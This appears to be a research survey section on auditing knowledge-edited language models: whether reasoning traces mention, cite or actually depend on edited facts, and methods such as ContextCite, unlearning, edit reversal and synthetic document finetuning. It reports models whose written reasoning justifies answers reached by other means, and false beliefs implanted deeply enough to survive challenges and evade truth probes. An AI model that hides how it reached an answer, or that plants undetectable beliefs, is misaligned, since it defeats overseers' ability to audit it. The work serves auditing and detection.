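Evidence from inside a model supports the idea that citing depends on surface features. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, ran Llama-3.1-8B with a relevant document and then with an irrelevant one, and used patching to compare the runs. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The activation at the answer was not among the strongest influences. When they amplified the components involved by 20%, the model supplied over 90%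 of the citations it had previously missed, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. Citing is therefore at least partly separable from answering. They suggest that the two may run in parallel, but they did not trace how the model produced its answers.

An edit log would often contain several entries about the same person. If the model chooses entries by matching names, it might cite the entry for Mathews's birthplace to support a sentence about his citizenship. The program's second step would catch that error unless the two entries had the same new object.

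Training on correct answers doesn't seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct answers. None followed the planted words significantly less often than the original model, and one followed them 3 points more often on the web dataset. The study could have reliably detected a change of about 7 points. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding a penalty to the training reward whenever a citation follows the planted words.

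### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a test closer to an in-context edit. They found a number, often a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number has taken it from the passages, while one that gives the original has answered from memory.

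Six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that the test could decide. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate generally rose with model size. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory. With an edit log, the equivalent would be a claim from memory with a citation attached, such as "Mathews was a citizen of the United States [412]".

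Abbas and colleagues tried to detect these claims with an entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, but it did no better than chance. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That may be true of ordinary retrieval, but it can't explain this result, because they had removed the original number from every passage. With Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained the claimed number, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. The entailment model failed to detect the contradiction. A program that searched the cited passage for the number would have caught all 35, so the edit checker's plain text comparison may work better here than a more sophisticated judge.

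A weakness of the comparison is that the program's check would pass a sentence that gives the false number but disputes it, just as a search for mentions passes a rejected edit. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number, stated the true one and objected that the source seemed wrong.

How often a model falls back on memory also depends on how far the edit is from the truth. Qwen2.5-7B did so 4.6% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. An early version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates because models could still get the original date from a heading. An operator who leaves the old fact elsewhere in the prompt could have the same problem.

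### Measuring influence by removing edits

An operator can also measure which edits influenced an answer without asking the model for citations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by removing parts of the prompt:

1. Divide the prompt into parts, such as one for each edit.
2. Remove a random selection of parts and calculate the probability p that the model would give its original answer. Repeat this with other selections.
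3. Convert each probability to ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which parts were present, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Each part's weight is its score.

Suppose the model answers "London" to the Mathews question with all three edits in the prompt. The probabilities below are invented. Edit 655, about Aaron's birthplace, makes no difference, so each row covers two prompts, one with the edit and one without.

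| Other edits in the prompt | Probability of "London" | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 412 and 977 | 98% | 3.89 |
| 412 only | 95% | 2.94 |
| 977 only | 90% | 2.20 |
| Neither | 2% | −3.89 |

With only three edits, we can use all eight combinations and leave out the penalty. The score for edit 412 is then the average value with it minus the average value without it:

(3.89 + 2.94)/2 − (2.20 − 3.89)/2 ≈ 4.3

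The same calculation gives about 3.5 for edit 977 and 0 for edit 655.

Removing one edit at a time would have missed this, because the model can reach London through either edit alone. The probability of London falls only to 90% without edit 412 and to 95% without edit 977. ContextCite avoids this mistake because some of its random selections remove both edits. But it gives both high scores, so it doesn't show which one the model used when both were available.

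In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, ContextCite worked with only 32 runs for a prompt of 98 sentences. When they hid malicious instructions in documents, it ranked those instructions as the most influential part of the prompt over 95% of the time. However, the operator needs access to the model's token probabilities, and Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models do not expose these in the form such methods require.

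If the operator scores only the word "London" and leaves the written trace in place, removing edit 412 may have little effect on the score, because the trace still includes the claim that Mathews was British. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticises a common family of attribution methods for ignoring such intermediate steps. One solution is to trace the answer back to the step it depended on, and then trace that step back to the edit. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies this method to multi-turn conversations. Combined with ContextCite, it raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7% with Qwen2.5-7B.

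Facts are harder to attribute to the context when they are also in the model's weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned models on a set of documents, then gave them prompts mixing passages from those documents with unfamiliar ones. Scores from ContextCite and two similar methods fell after the fine-tuning. None of the four methods tested reliably distinguished the familiar passages from the unfamiliar ones. The best reached 52%, and guessing would give 50%.

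Trinh and colleagues regard the lower scores as a failure, since a passage may support the answer even if the model already knew its content. For an auditor, though, a low score can be correct when deleting the entry would leave the answer unchanged. Trinh and colleagues' labels record whether a passage was in the training data, not whether the model relied on it for a particular answer, so the 52% doesn't directly measure how well these methods detect use.

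### Teaching a model to cite what is in its weights

A weight edit adds nothing to the prompt that could be numbered or removed, so the model would have to learn the edit's number along with the fact. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this with documents in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They generated 100,000 short documents about fictional people and gave each an identifier built from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents with the identifiers inserted. They then trained it to answer questions and cite identifiers for half the documents, and tested it on the other half.

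When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of the document, the model learned to produce it after the whole document but not after a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. When the model answered correctly, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time, or 39.8% with random eight-digit numbers, which are more like edit numbers. Putting the identifier once at the end also worked if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

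In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind CRANE, moved to real web pages, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, and also used newly written fictional documents. They used titles as identifiers. In "passive indexing", the model sees each title after its text. "Active indexing" adds generated questions and answers that give the model practice in recalling facts from a title and the title from facts. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's first choice of title was right for the fictional documents.

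| What the model is given | Passive | Passive, more repetition | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

Only the last row matters for an audit, and even with active indexing the model gets only about half of those titles right. More repetition helped the model memorise which title belonged to which document, but did not help it cite the title when answering. Performance was still improving when the generated text reached 16 times the length of the original documents, so 54.2% is probably not the limit.

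None of these studies tests edited facts. Synthetic document finetuning would be the easiest method to test first, because the operator already generates the documents and could add "412" after each sentence that relies on Mathews's British citizenship. Edits might also be easier to cite than documents, because Khalifa and colleagues found that documents with more facts were harder to cite, and each log entry contains only one fact. ROME is less suitable because it inserts a single association, so the operator would need a second edit to link the citizenship to its number. The model might then recall the number without having used the citizenship.

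Both groups found that models learn identifiers more easily when they are meaningful names rather than numbers. But a model could construct a name like "mathews-citizenship-uk" from the sentence it had just written, without having learned any link to the log. A correct random number is harder to guess, so it is better evidence of that link.

An edited model would also have to leave unedited facts uncited. Khalifa and colleagues restricted their model to existing document identifiers, so it always cited a document. A model restricted to edit identifiers in the same way would cite an edit for Aaron's American citizenship, which nobody had changed. A test on edits should therefore include questions about unedited facts and count how often the model cites an edit anyway.

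## Removing a stated fact to see whether the answer changes

Neither a mention nor a correct citation proves that the model used an edit. To find out whether it did, a researcher has to remove something and run the model again. Most published tests remove a sentence from the trace or knowledge from the weights, but with an edited model the researcher can also remove the edit.

### Changing the text of the trace

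In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 reasoning traces for each question, most of them three to six sentences long, and then altered the text.

In one test, they kept only the first sentence or two of the trace and asked for the answer immediately. If the answer matched the one after the full trace, the missing sentences had not affected it. In another, a second model introduced a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. With the Mathews question, a researcher might change the first sentence to "Mathews was a citizen of France". If the model then answers "Paris", its answer depends on the country it has just read, but if it still answers "London", it got the country from somewhere else.

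The results depended heavily on the task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Without a trace, the model could answer 82% to 96% of the science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems. The Mathews question needs no calculation, so it is probably more like the science questions.

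Larger models relied on their traces less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. In the 2023 tests, replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, but Greenblatt found in 2026 that filler helps some newer models.

These tests change the written reasoning but leave the edited fact in place. An in-context edit is still in the prompt and a weight edit is still in the weights, so a model can recall Mathews's citizenship again after the sentence stating it is removed. If the answer stays the same, the sentence may have had no effect on the original answer, or the model may have used it but been able to replace it. A changed answer is better evidence that the model used the sentence, but it doesn't show that the sentence came from the edit, because a model that goes from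 "France" to "Paris" would do so wherever "France" came from.

### Unlearning one step at a time

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to remove the knowledge as well as the words. Their method, FUR (Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps), works like this:

1. The model writes a trace and gives an answer, and a program splits the trace into sentences.
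2. The researcher takes a copy of the model and trains it to find one of those sentences less likely. The training changes only the second weight matrix of each feed-forward module, the kind of matrix that ROME edits. It targets nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, so that the copy loses the content of the sentence and not the ability to write reasoning. A second training term holds the copy's predictions steady on four sentences from other traces.
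3. The copy answers the question directly, without a trace, because a new trace could bring the missing fact back into the context.
4. If the answer has changed, the sentence counts as faithful. The researcher then repeats the process for the next sentence with a fresh copy.

Let M be the original model, y its answer, M⁽ⁱ⁾ the copy that has unlearned step i, and y⁽ⁱ⁾ that copy's answer. Tutek and colleagues define one score for the whole trace and one for each step:

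FF-hard = 1 if y⁽ⁱ⁾ ≠ y for at least one step i, and 0 otherwise

FF-soft(i) = p(y | M) − p(y | M⁽ⁱ⁾)

Suppose the edited model gives "London" a probability of 80% before it unlearns the sentence about Mathews's citizenship and 30% afterward. That step has a soft score of 0.5. If another city is then the most likely answer, the whole trace has a hard score of 1.

Tutek and colleagues ran the test on four small models, using about 230 questions from each of four datasets. The table compares FUR with their version of the inserted-mistake test on two of the datasets, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge). Each figure is the share of traces for which at least one intervention changed the answer.

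| Model | ARC: unlearning | ARC: mistake | StrategyQA: unlearning | StrategyQA: mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 39.6% | 16.2% | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.4% | 31.1% | 71.0% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0% | 31.6% | 48.2% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 39.1% | 27.6% | 22.2% | 49.7% |

Unlearning gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations. Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests that alter only the text may underestimate how faithful traces are.

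The hard score is lenient, though, because the method gets about eight chances to change the answer, one for each sentence in a typical trace. As a control, Tutek and colleagues asked each copy 20 other questions from the same dataset, and between 0.5% and 5% of those answers changed too. If unlearning changed unrelated answers 3% of the time, and did so independently in each of the eight copies, about 22% of traces would pass by accident (1 − 0.97⁸).

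The figures for single steps are more convincing. When LLaMA-3-8B unlearned one step of an ARC trace, its answer to that question changed 19.8% of the time, while its answers to unrelated questions changed 1.7% of the time. For Phi-3-mini on StrategyQA, the weakest case, the figures were 8.2% and 1.8%. These gaps are too large to be explained by general damage to the model, so the steps did affect the answers.

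I find another of their arguments less persuasive. Across training strengths, a model's answer changed more often when it unlearned a step more thoroughly (a correlation of 0.935), and they take this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also damages the model more. At the harshest setting for LLaMA-3-8B on StrategyQA, the answer changed for 96.7% of the questions, and about 40% of the unrelated answers also changed.

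### Which steps people would have picked

An auditor reading a trace tends to trust the sentence that most obviously supports the answer. To test whether these are the sentences that matter, Tutek and colleagues asked 15 volunteer graduate students familiar with language technology to rate 100 steps from 1 to 5 for how well they supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated with the soft scores at only 0.15. The correlation rose to 0.27 after excluding steps whose removal had made the original answer more likely.

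The sample makes that figure hard to interpret. Unlearning the step had lowered the answer's probability by more than half for 60 of the 100 steps and by a quarter to a half for 20 more. For the other 20, it had raised the probability by at least a quarter. The sample left out steps that made little difference, so the volunteers were mostly comparing influential steps with one another. They might be better at telling influential steps from those with little effect, which is what an auditor needs to do. Only one person rated each step, which adds noise. Still, a reader's judgment of which step influenced the answer is clearly not a substitute for a test.

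### Where the unlearning test doesn't apply

FUR works only on questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. Tutek and colleagues impose this rule because they can assume that both answers come from the same reasoning only when the answers match. The rule excludes every question for which the model needs to write down the bridge entity, which are the cases where a trace is most trustworthy. For the remaining questions, FUR shows that the knowledge in a sentence also supports the answer the model gives without writing a trace, but not that the model relied on that sentence when it did write one.

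Unlearning can also affect facts other than the one it targets. A model trained to assign a lower probability to "Mathews was a citizen of the United Kingdom" may also assign a lower probability to other facts about Mathews, or about the United Kingdom and its capital. If it then stops answering "London", any of these changes could be the cause. Tutek and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their sports questions. Many of those questions share the same facts, so even precise unlearning could change the answers to other questions.

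An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret, because the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the trace may be unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound. The test fails for in-context edits because the fact is still in the prompt, regardless of what was removed from the weights.

Different tests can also rank models differently. When *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied FUR and a filler test to traces that didn't mention a planted hint, the Llama models did better on FUR and Gemma-3-4B did better on the filler test. Gemma seems to depend more on the text in its context, and the Llama models more on information stored in their weights.

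### When the test changes the mechanism

Any intervention on a trace puts the model in an unusual situation, and the model may then work differently. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, found evidence of this in a very simple task. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, add pairs of three-digit numbers in writing, and put 256 of its traces into a standard format. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

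First they changed one digit in a step and looked at the number the model wrote next. If "511 + 30" becomes "611 + 30", a model that follows its own working should write 641. Averaged over the steps, the model followed the changed digit 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

They then let the model continue freely after the change and labelled 60 of the results by hand.

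| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Gave the right answer without dealing with the error | 13.3% |
| Added a needless step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |

One of the needless steps appeared in a trace for 252 + 175. The number to add was 500 in the altered text, and the model wrote "252 + 500 − 325" and reached the correct answer, 427. It could hardly have found 325 without already having the answer. Kang and colleagues conclude that the traces partly cause the answer and partly justify it.

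Their last experiment complicates that conclusion. They suspected that the model was detecting the altered number and then avoiding it, so they tested the role of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its text. They recorded attention patterns from 20 undisturbed sums and forced the model to use them on the altered traces. At the step they tested, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. With patterns recorded from disturbed sums, it followed the number only 14.7% of the time, so freezing attention doesn't in itself explain the rise.

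The 21.1% alone would suggest that the model mostly doesn't use the step to reach its answer. The other figure suggests that it normally does, but stops when the number looks wrong. The result also depended on how the altered number was inserted. When Kang and colleagues inserted it by patching the network's activations, the model mostly followed it in layers 5 to 19 and mostly ignored it in earlier or later ones.

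The effect was weaker at most other steps, and an arithmetic error is unusually easy to spot. But the inserted-mistake test has the same weakness when it is used on edited facts. An inserted sentence saying that Mathews is French contradicts the edit, which is still in the prompt or the weights, so the model can detect the change and work around it.

### Withdrawing the edit

Edits avoid much of this trouble because the researcher made the change and can undo it. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* already uses edits to produce answers with known causes. It edits one copy of a model to make Berlin the capital of France and another to make London the capital. Both copies should answer no when asked whether the capital is Paris, but for different reasons, so each copy's explanation should be unfaithful if attributed to the other. A good measure of faithfulness should make it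 possible to match each explanation to its copy.

The same property lets a researcher test directly whether the model used an edit. The researcher asks a question with all the edits in place, stores the trace and the answer, then withdraws one edit and asks again. The model writes its own trace in both runs, so there is no doctored sentence for it to detect. The researcher also knows which answer to expect. Without the Mathews edit, the answer should change from "London" to "Washington", and a change to "Birmingham" would suggest that something else had gone wrong. FUR, by contrast, counts any change of answer.

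The test needs some care in its design:

- **Repeat runs.** Models can change their answers for no reason, so the researcher should also withdraw an irrelevant edit, such as the one to Aaron's birthplace, and count how often the answer changes then.
- **Different answers.** The old and new facts have to lead to different answers, which rules out questions such as the main language of Mathews's country.
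- **Overlapping edits.** The researcher has to withdraw edits that lead to the same answer, such as the Mathews edit and the one that makes London the American capital, together as well as separately.

Crossing the result with what was written in the trace gives a two-by-two table. The invented numbers below describe 200 questions, each paired with one edit from the log.

| | Answer changes without the edit | Answer stays the same | Total |
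|---|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the edit | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

In this example, 90 of the 120 mentions (75%) were of facts the model used. This measures the second audit condition, that the model used the facts it mentioned. The trace mentioned the fact in 90 of the 110 uses (82%), which measures the first condition, that the trace mentions the facts the model used. Hint tests produce only the percentage of uses that were mentioned.

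The answer depended on the edit in 55% of all cases. That share was 75% when the trace mentioned the edit and 25% (20 out of 80) when it did not. The trace is informative here, but an auditor who assumed that unmentioned edits had no effect would be wrong in a quarter of those cases.

Overlapping edits can change the result. Suppose that in 10 of the 30 cases with a mention and no change, the log contained a second edit that led to the same answer, and the answer changed when the researcher removed both. If those 10 count as uses, 100 of the 120 mentions are correct and 100 of the 120 uses are mentioned, or 83% in each case. Counting them as uses is a judgement call, because removing both edits shows that at least one mattered, but not which one the model relied on.

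The mix of questions matters even more. With ten times as many unused edits, mentioned at the same rate, there would be 300 false mentions instead of 30. Only 23% of mentions (90 out of 390) would be of edits the model used, although it would still mention 82% of the edits it used. In practice a model is unlikely to mention irrelevant edits so often, but the example shows why the test questions should resemble the ones users ask.

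The test is easy to run for in-context edits, since you only have to delete a line from the prompt. But an edit can change the answer even if the sentence that mentions it has no effect. A case in the top left of the table therefore shows that the mention was correct, but not that the written step affected the answer.

### Reversing edits inside the model

Weight edits are harder to remove than stated facts. If other edits followed, subtracting a saved ROME update doesn't quite restore the model that would have existed without it, because the later edits were calculated with that update in place. An operator who has no saved updates must find the edit in the weights.

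*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* does this without the log or the original model. Its reversal method splits an edited weight matrix into simple components ordered by size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … , with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Here each u and v is a vector and each σ is the size of a component. A ROME edit has to make its new object very prominent, so the edit tends to lie in the largest components. Dropping the first few components removes most of the edit and leaves most of the matrix intact. After reversal, the model's next word matched the unedited model's for up to 94.5% of edits with GPT-2 XL, 80% with GPT-J and Llama-3, and 63% with Qwen2.5.

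Removing an edit is easier than restoring the answer it replaced. One of the paper's edits changed Llama-3's answer about the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium. After the edit was reversed, the model answered the United States. If this happened with Mathews, a changed answer would still show that an edit had mattered, but it might not match the model's original answer.

The paper's tracing method, EditScope, recovers the new object itself. It inserts 600 matrices, each with one known edit, into the model one at a time, feeds the model five meaningless tokens, and trains other weights in the model until it outputs the edited object. When given a new matrix edited with ROME, the trained model named the object correctly 91% to 99% of the time. For the Mathews edit, it should output "United Kingdom", which would narrow the search considerably. Accuracy was 66% to 91% for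 MEMIT but under 3% for AlphaEdit, which makes the new object less prominent.

Original facts seem to survive editing fairly well. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that zeroes a fixed set of weights in the edited layer, between 4.5% and 15.3% depending on the model and method. Applying the mask to ROME or MEMIT edits it had not been trained on made the model prefer the old object over the new one again in 68% to 82% of cases. They conclude that these methods suppress the old fact instead of erasing it. This helps the withdrawal test, which relies on the old answer coming back.

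Dropping components or applying a mask, however, can't target a single edit. An auditor without a log can still use either method to check whether weight edits influenced an answer at all. If the answer changes from "London" to "Washington" after a general reversal, and nothing unusual appeared in the trace, an edit was probably left out of the trace. But the auditor still doesn't know which edit it was, and the reversal can disturb other parts of the model.

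Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, come closer to reversing chosen edits. They start from the same large components but shrink individual entries within them. They use training to select which entries to shrink, so that the model's output on the chosen facts moves towards what it would be without the large components. The method needs the subject and relation of each chosen fact, but not the original model.

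Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits and reversed 50. With ROME edits on Llama-3-8B, the model's next word matched the unedited model's for 76% of the reversed facts, up from 28% before the reversal, and it stayed the same for 84% of the other edits. With MEMIT edits, the figures were 59% and 55%. Editing the chosen facts back with AlphaEdit was about as effective on the ROME edits and kept 91% of the others, though it usually preserved fewer on a second dataset. The withdrawal test only requires reversing one fact at a time, which disturbed the remaining edits much less.

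Detection methods instead test whether an output results from an edit. If a detector flagged an output as edited and the trace mentioned no edit, that would expose an omission without anyone having to remove a stated fact. According to *Position* (2025), which argues that knowledge editing poses safety risks, existing detectors need labelled training examples and a list of facts to check, and they have trouble with some editing methods. They also examine facts individually, so a detector might correctly flag Mathews's citizenship as edited without establishing that a later answer about a capital depended on it.

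In-context edits can need reversing too, if someone has secretly added them to a user's prompt. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) adds specially trained tokens to the model's vocabulary to try to restore its original answer while the edit is still in the prompt. An operator who controls the prompt can delete the line instead. To be able to reverse a weight edit, an operator can save the update, or a copy of the model from before it, when making the edit.

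## Facts implanted through synthetic documents: stated in the trace but not marked as edits

An operator who saved an update can withdraw it, but must first identify it as the likely cause of a wrong answer. The trace may not help with this, even if it states the edited fact and the model used that fact. This is usually the case after synthetic document finetuning, which can make a model state a false fact, reason from it and defend it much as it would a true one. The first two audit conditions may hold, but nothing in the text distinguishes the implanted fact from everything else the model has learned.

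The safety lab Apollo Research has been using the method "quite a bit", according to *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026).

### How the documents are made

Slocum and colleagues implanted each fact in five steps:

1. **Describe a world in which the fact is true.** One of their facts was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022. (In reality, they rejected it.) The description gives a result of 52% to 48%, a name for the amendment, an account of rural turnout and the legal aftermath.
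2. **Generate varied documents.** Each text is about 500 tokens long.
3. **Criticise and revise them.** The revisions that helped most made the texts agree with the description and state its claims more directly. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less.
4. **Add a masked tag.** Every document starts with the same short tag. The model reads the tag during training but is not trained to produce it.
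5. **Mix in ordinary web pages and finetune.**

The variety in the second step helps the model work out what follows from the fact. When Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of the description instead, the model was worse at this, though it answered direct questions roughly as well.

The last two steps make the model less likely to mention the fact where it doesn't belong. In one example, a model implanted with a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. An auditor would have to count this as a mention without use, which breaks the second condition. The model learns to associate the subject with the tag, so it mentions the subject less often when the tag is absent.

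### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They measure whether the model applies the fact in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps to the fact when challenged (robustness) and whether its activations represent the fact as true. They tested 24 false facts in four classes. The cutoff is the date when the model's original training data ends.

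| Class | Example | What the fact contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports in the training data |
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |

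The Mathews edit is closest to the third class, since it contradicts the record but is easy to imagine.

The researchers compared synthetic documents with AlphaEdit and with prompting, for which they used the best of 20 persuasive prompts that Claude wrote for each fact. To test generality, they set practical tasks, asked about consequences and requested rough estimates. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model might have to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, except on practical tasks involving egregious facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed.

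The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it is designed to change single associations, such as Mathews's citizenship. Slocum and colleagues had to split each description into one-sentence claims, and they note that long claims blur the representations that AlphaEdit edits. The result is good evidence about facts that take a paragraph to explain, but weak evidence about the Mathews edit.

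One of the published estimates also shows that a model's mention of a fact is weak evidence that the fact affected its answer. The implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios because of an effect called Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring. The models were asked to estimate the tuition revenue of certain graduate programmes in psychology and finance. The prompted model named the anchoring effect as a reason for the programmes' growth and estimated $23 million. The model edited with AlphaEdit did not use the fact and estimated $23.4 million. These are single outputs, but nothing suggests that the fact changed the prompted model's estimate.

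The methods differed most when the models were challenged. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. When asked about Kansas, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model answered that voters had defeated it. Models trained on documents also mostly treated the implanted facts as true when asked to find errors in a text that stated them, and when another model argued against them in a four-turn debate.

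Training implanted egregiously false facts less firmly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. An auditor who asks a model to check its own trace would therefore tend to catch absurd edits and miss believable ones, which a human reader is also likely to miss.

### Does longer reasoning expose the fact?

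A model that thinks for longer has more chances to notice a contradiction. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and six implanted facts. Two were egregious (the cake temperature and a made-up programming convention), two were subtle (Roman concrete and the rebound of Antarctic bedrock) and two concerned events before the cutoff (Kansas and Relyvrio). They lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

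- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thinking.
- They gave instructions that called for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They told the model to think for a simulated period, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced an exact number of thinking tokens, by cutting long traces short and preventing short ones from ending.

In every version, they also told the model to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. None of the four methods consistently reduced its belief in the implanted facts. The model rarely began a trace with one version of a fact and ended with the other (10% of cases or fewer). When it did, it usually ended with the true version if the implanted fact was egregious, and with the implanted version if it was more plausible.

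In the cake example, the model mentions both temperatures in its trace, acknowledges that 350°F is common advice, and settles on 450°F. This looks like a careful decision between two recipes. The model states both the implanted fact and the fact it replaced, but nothing in the trace indicates that the 450°F figure was implanted. A reader who didn't already know the right temperature might find the trace more convincing because it considers the alternative.

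The experiment was limited to 1,200 thinking tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that, but current models can reason productively for far longer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had never rewarded the model for questioning firmly held beliefs, and that future training might. The model may have switched rarely because the first statement in the trace fixed the answer, or because the same altered weights produced both the statement and the answer.

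### What probes can detect

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, then applied it to statements of the implanted facts and the originals. For most facts outside the egregious class, the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original as false. This happened with both prompting and synthetic documents, so the probe is a weak test of how deep a belief goes.

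In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 other facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate false from true on 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. These adversarial probes identified most of the implanted false facts, but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

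The implanted true facts served as a control. Without them, a probe could succeed by detecting anything learned from synthetic documents. When Slocum and colleagues removed this control, detection of the before-cutoff facts improved, so the training itself leaves detectable signs. All of the after-cutoff facts still passed as ordinary knowledge.

Even a successful probe may be detecting style. One of the adversarial probes relied partly on features for "normal" or conventional things, and the synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. Slocum and colleagues therefore caution that a probe can pick out a fact without the model disbelieving it.

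The larger problem for an audit is that these probes detect falsehoods, and an operator's log may consist mostly of true corrections, which even a perfect truth probe would not flag. Training an adversarial probe also requires labelled examples of implanted facts, so the auditor must already have part of a log or implant some facts to train on.

### Matching a trace to the edit log

An auditor with a complete log of edits usually doesn't need probes. If the trace states that cakes bake at 450°F, searching the log for "cake" finds the entry. The log should also contain the full description of the invented world, because the model learns all of it. For example, the cake description also recommends frozen butter. If the entry recorded only the temperature, it would not match a recipe that called for frozen butter because of the edit.

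The invented details can also help trace an output to its source. The model's answer about Kansas called the amendment "Value the Unborn" (the real one was called "Value Them Both"), and another of its outputs mentioned opposition in Camden County, which was also invented in the description. Searching the stored descriptions for either name finds the source. The newspaper articles that Gao and colleagues' models cited could be used in the same way.

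Two kinds of case remain difficult. In the first, the answer depends on a consequence of the implanted fact. If a model's estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget is too high because it is based on ovens wearing out quickly, the trace may include oven repairs but no temperature. The log has no entry about repairs. This will happen more often the more thoroughly the documents have integrated the fact into the model's other knowledge.

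The second is a coincidental match between the trace and the log. The unedited model already tended to agree with the after-cutoff facts, because they describe the world as it was before a surprising event. One such fact was that an uprising against the Assad regime failed in December 2024. A model with older training data would probably assume that the regime was still in power, so a trace that states this would fit the log entry even if the edit had no effect. The withdrawal test can settle whether the edit had an effect. Slocum and colleagues trained LoRA weights, which an operator can store separately and detach, although detaching them removes everything from that training run.

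An operator might also label the documents themselves. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The model still took in the facts, except for the egregious ones. An honest notice such as "this records edit 412" would therefore probably not stop the model from learning the edited fact. But research on citing trained documents suggests that the model would repeat the number in a trace only if the number followed each statement of the fact in the documents.

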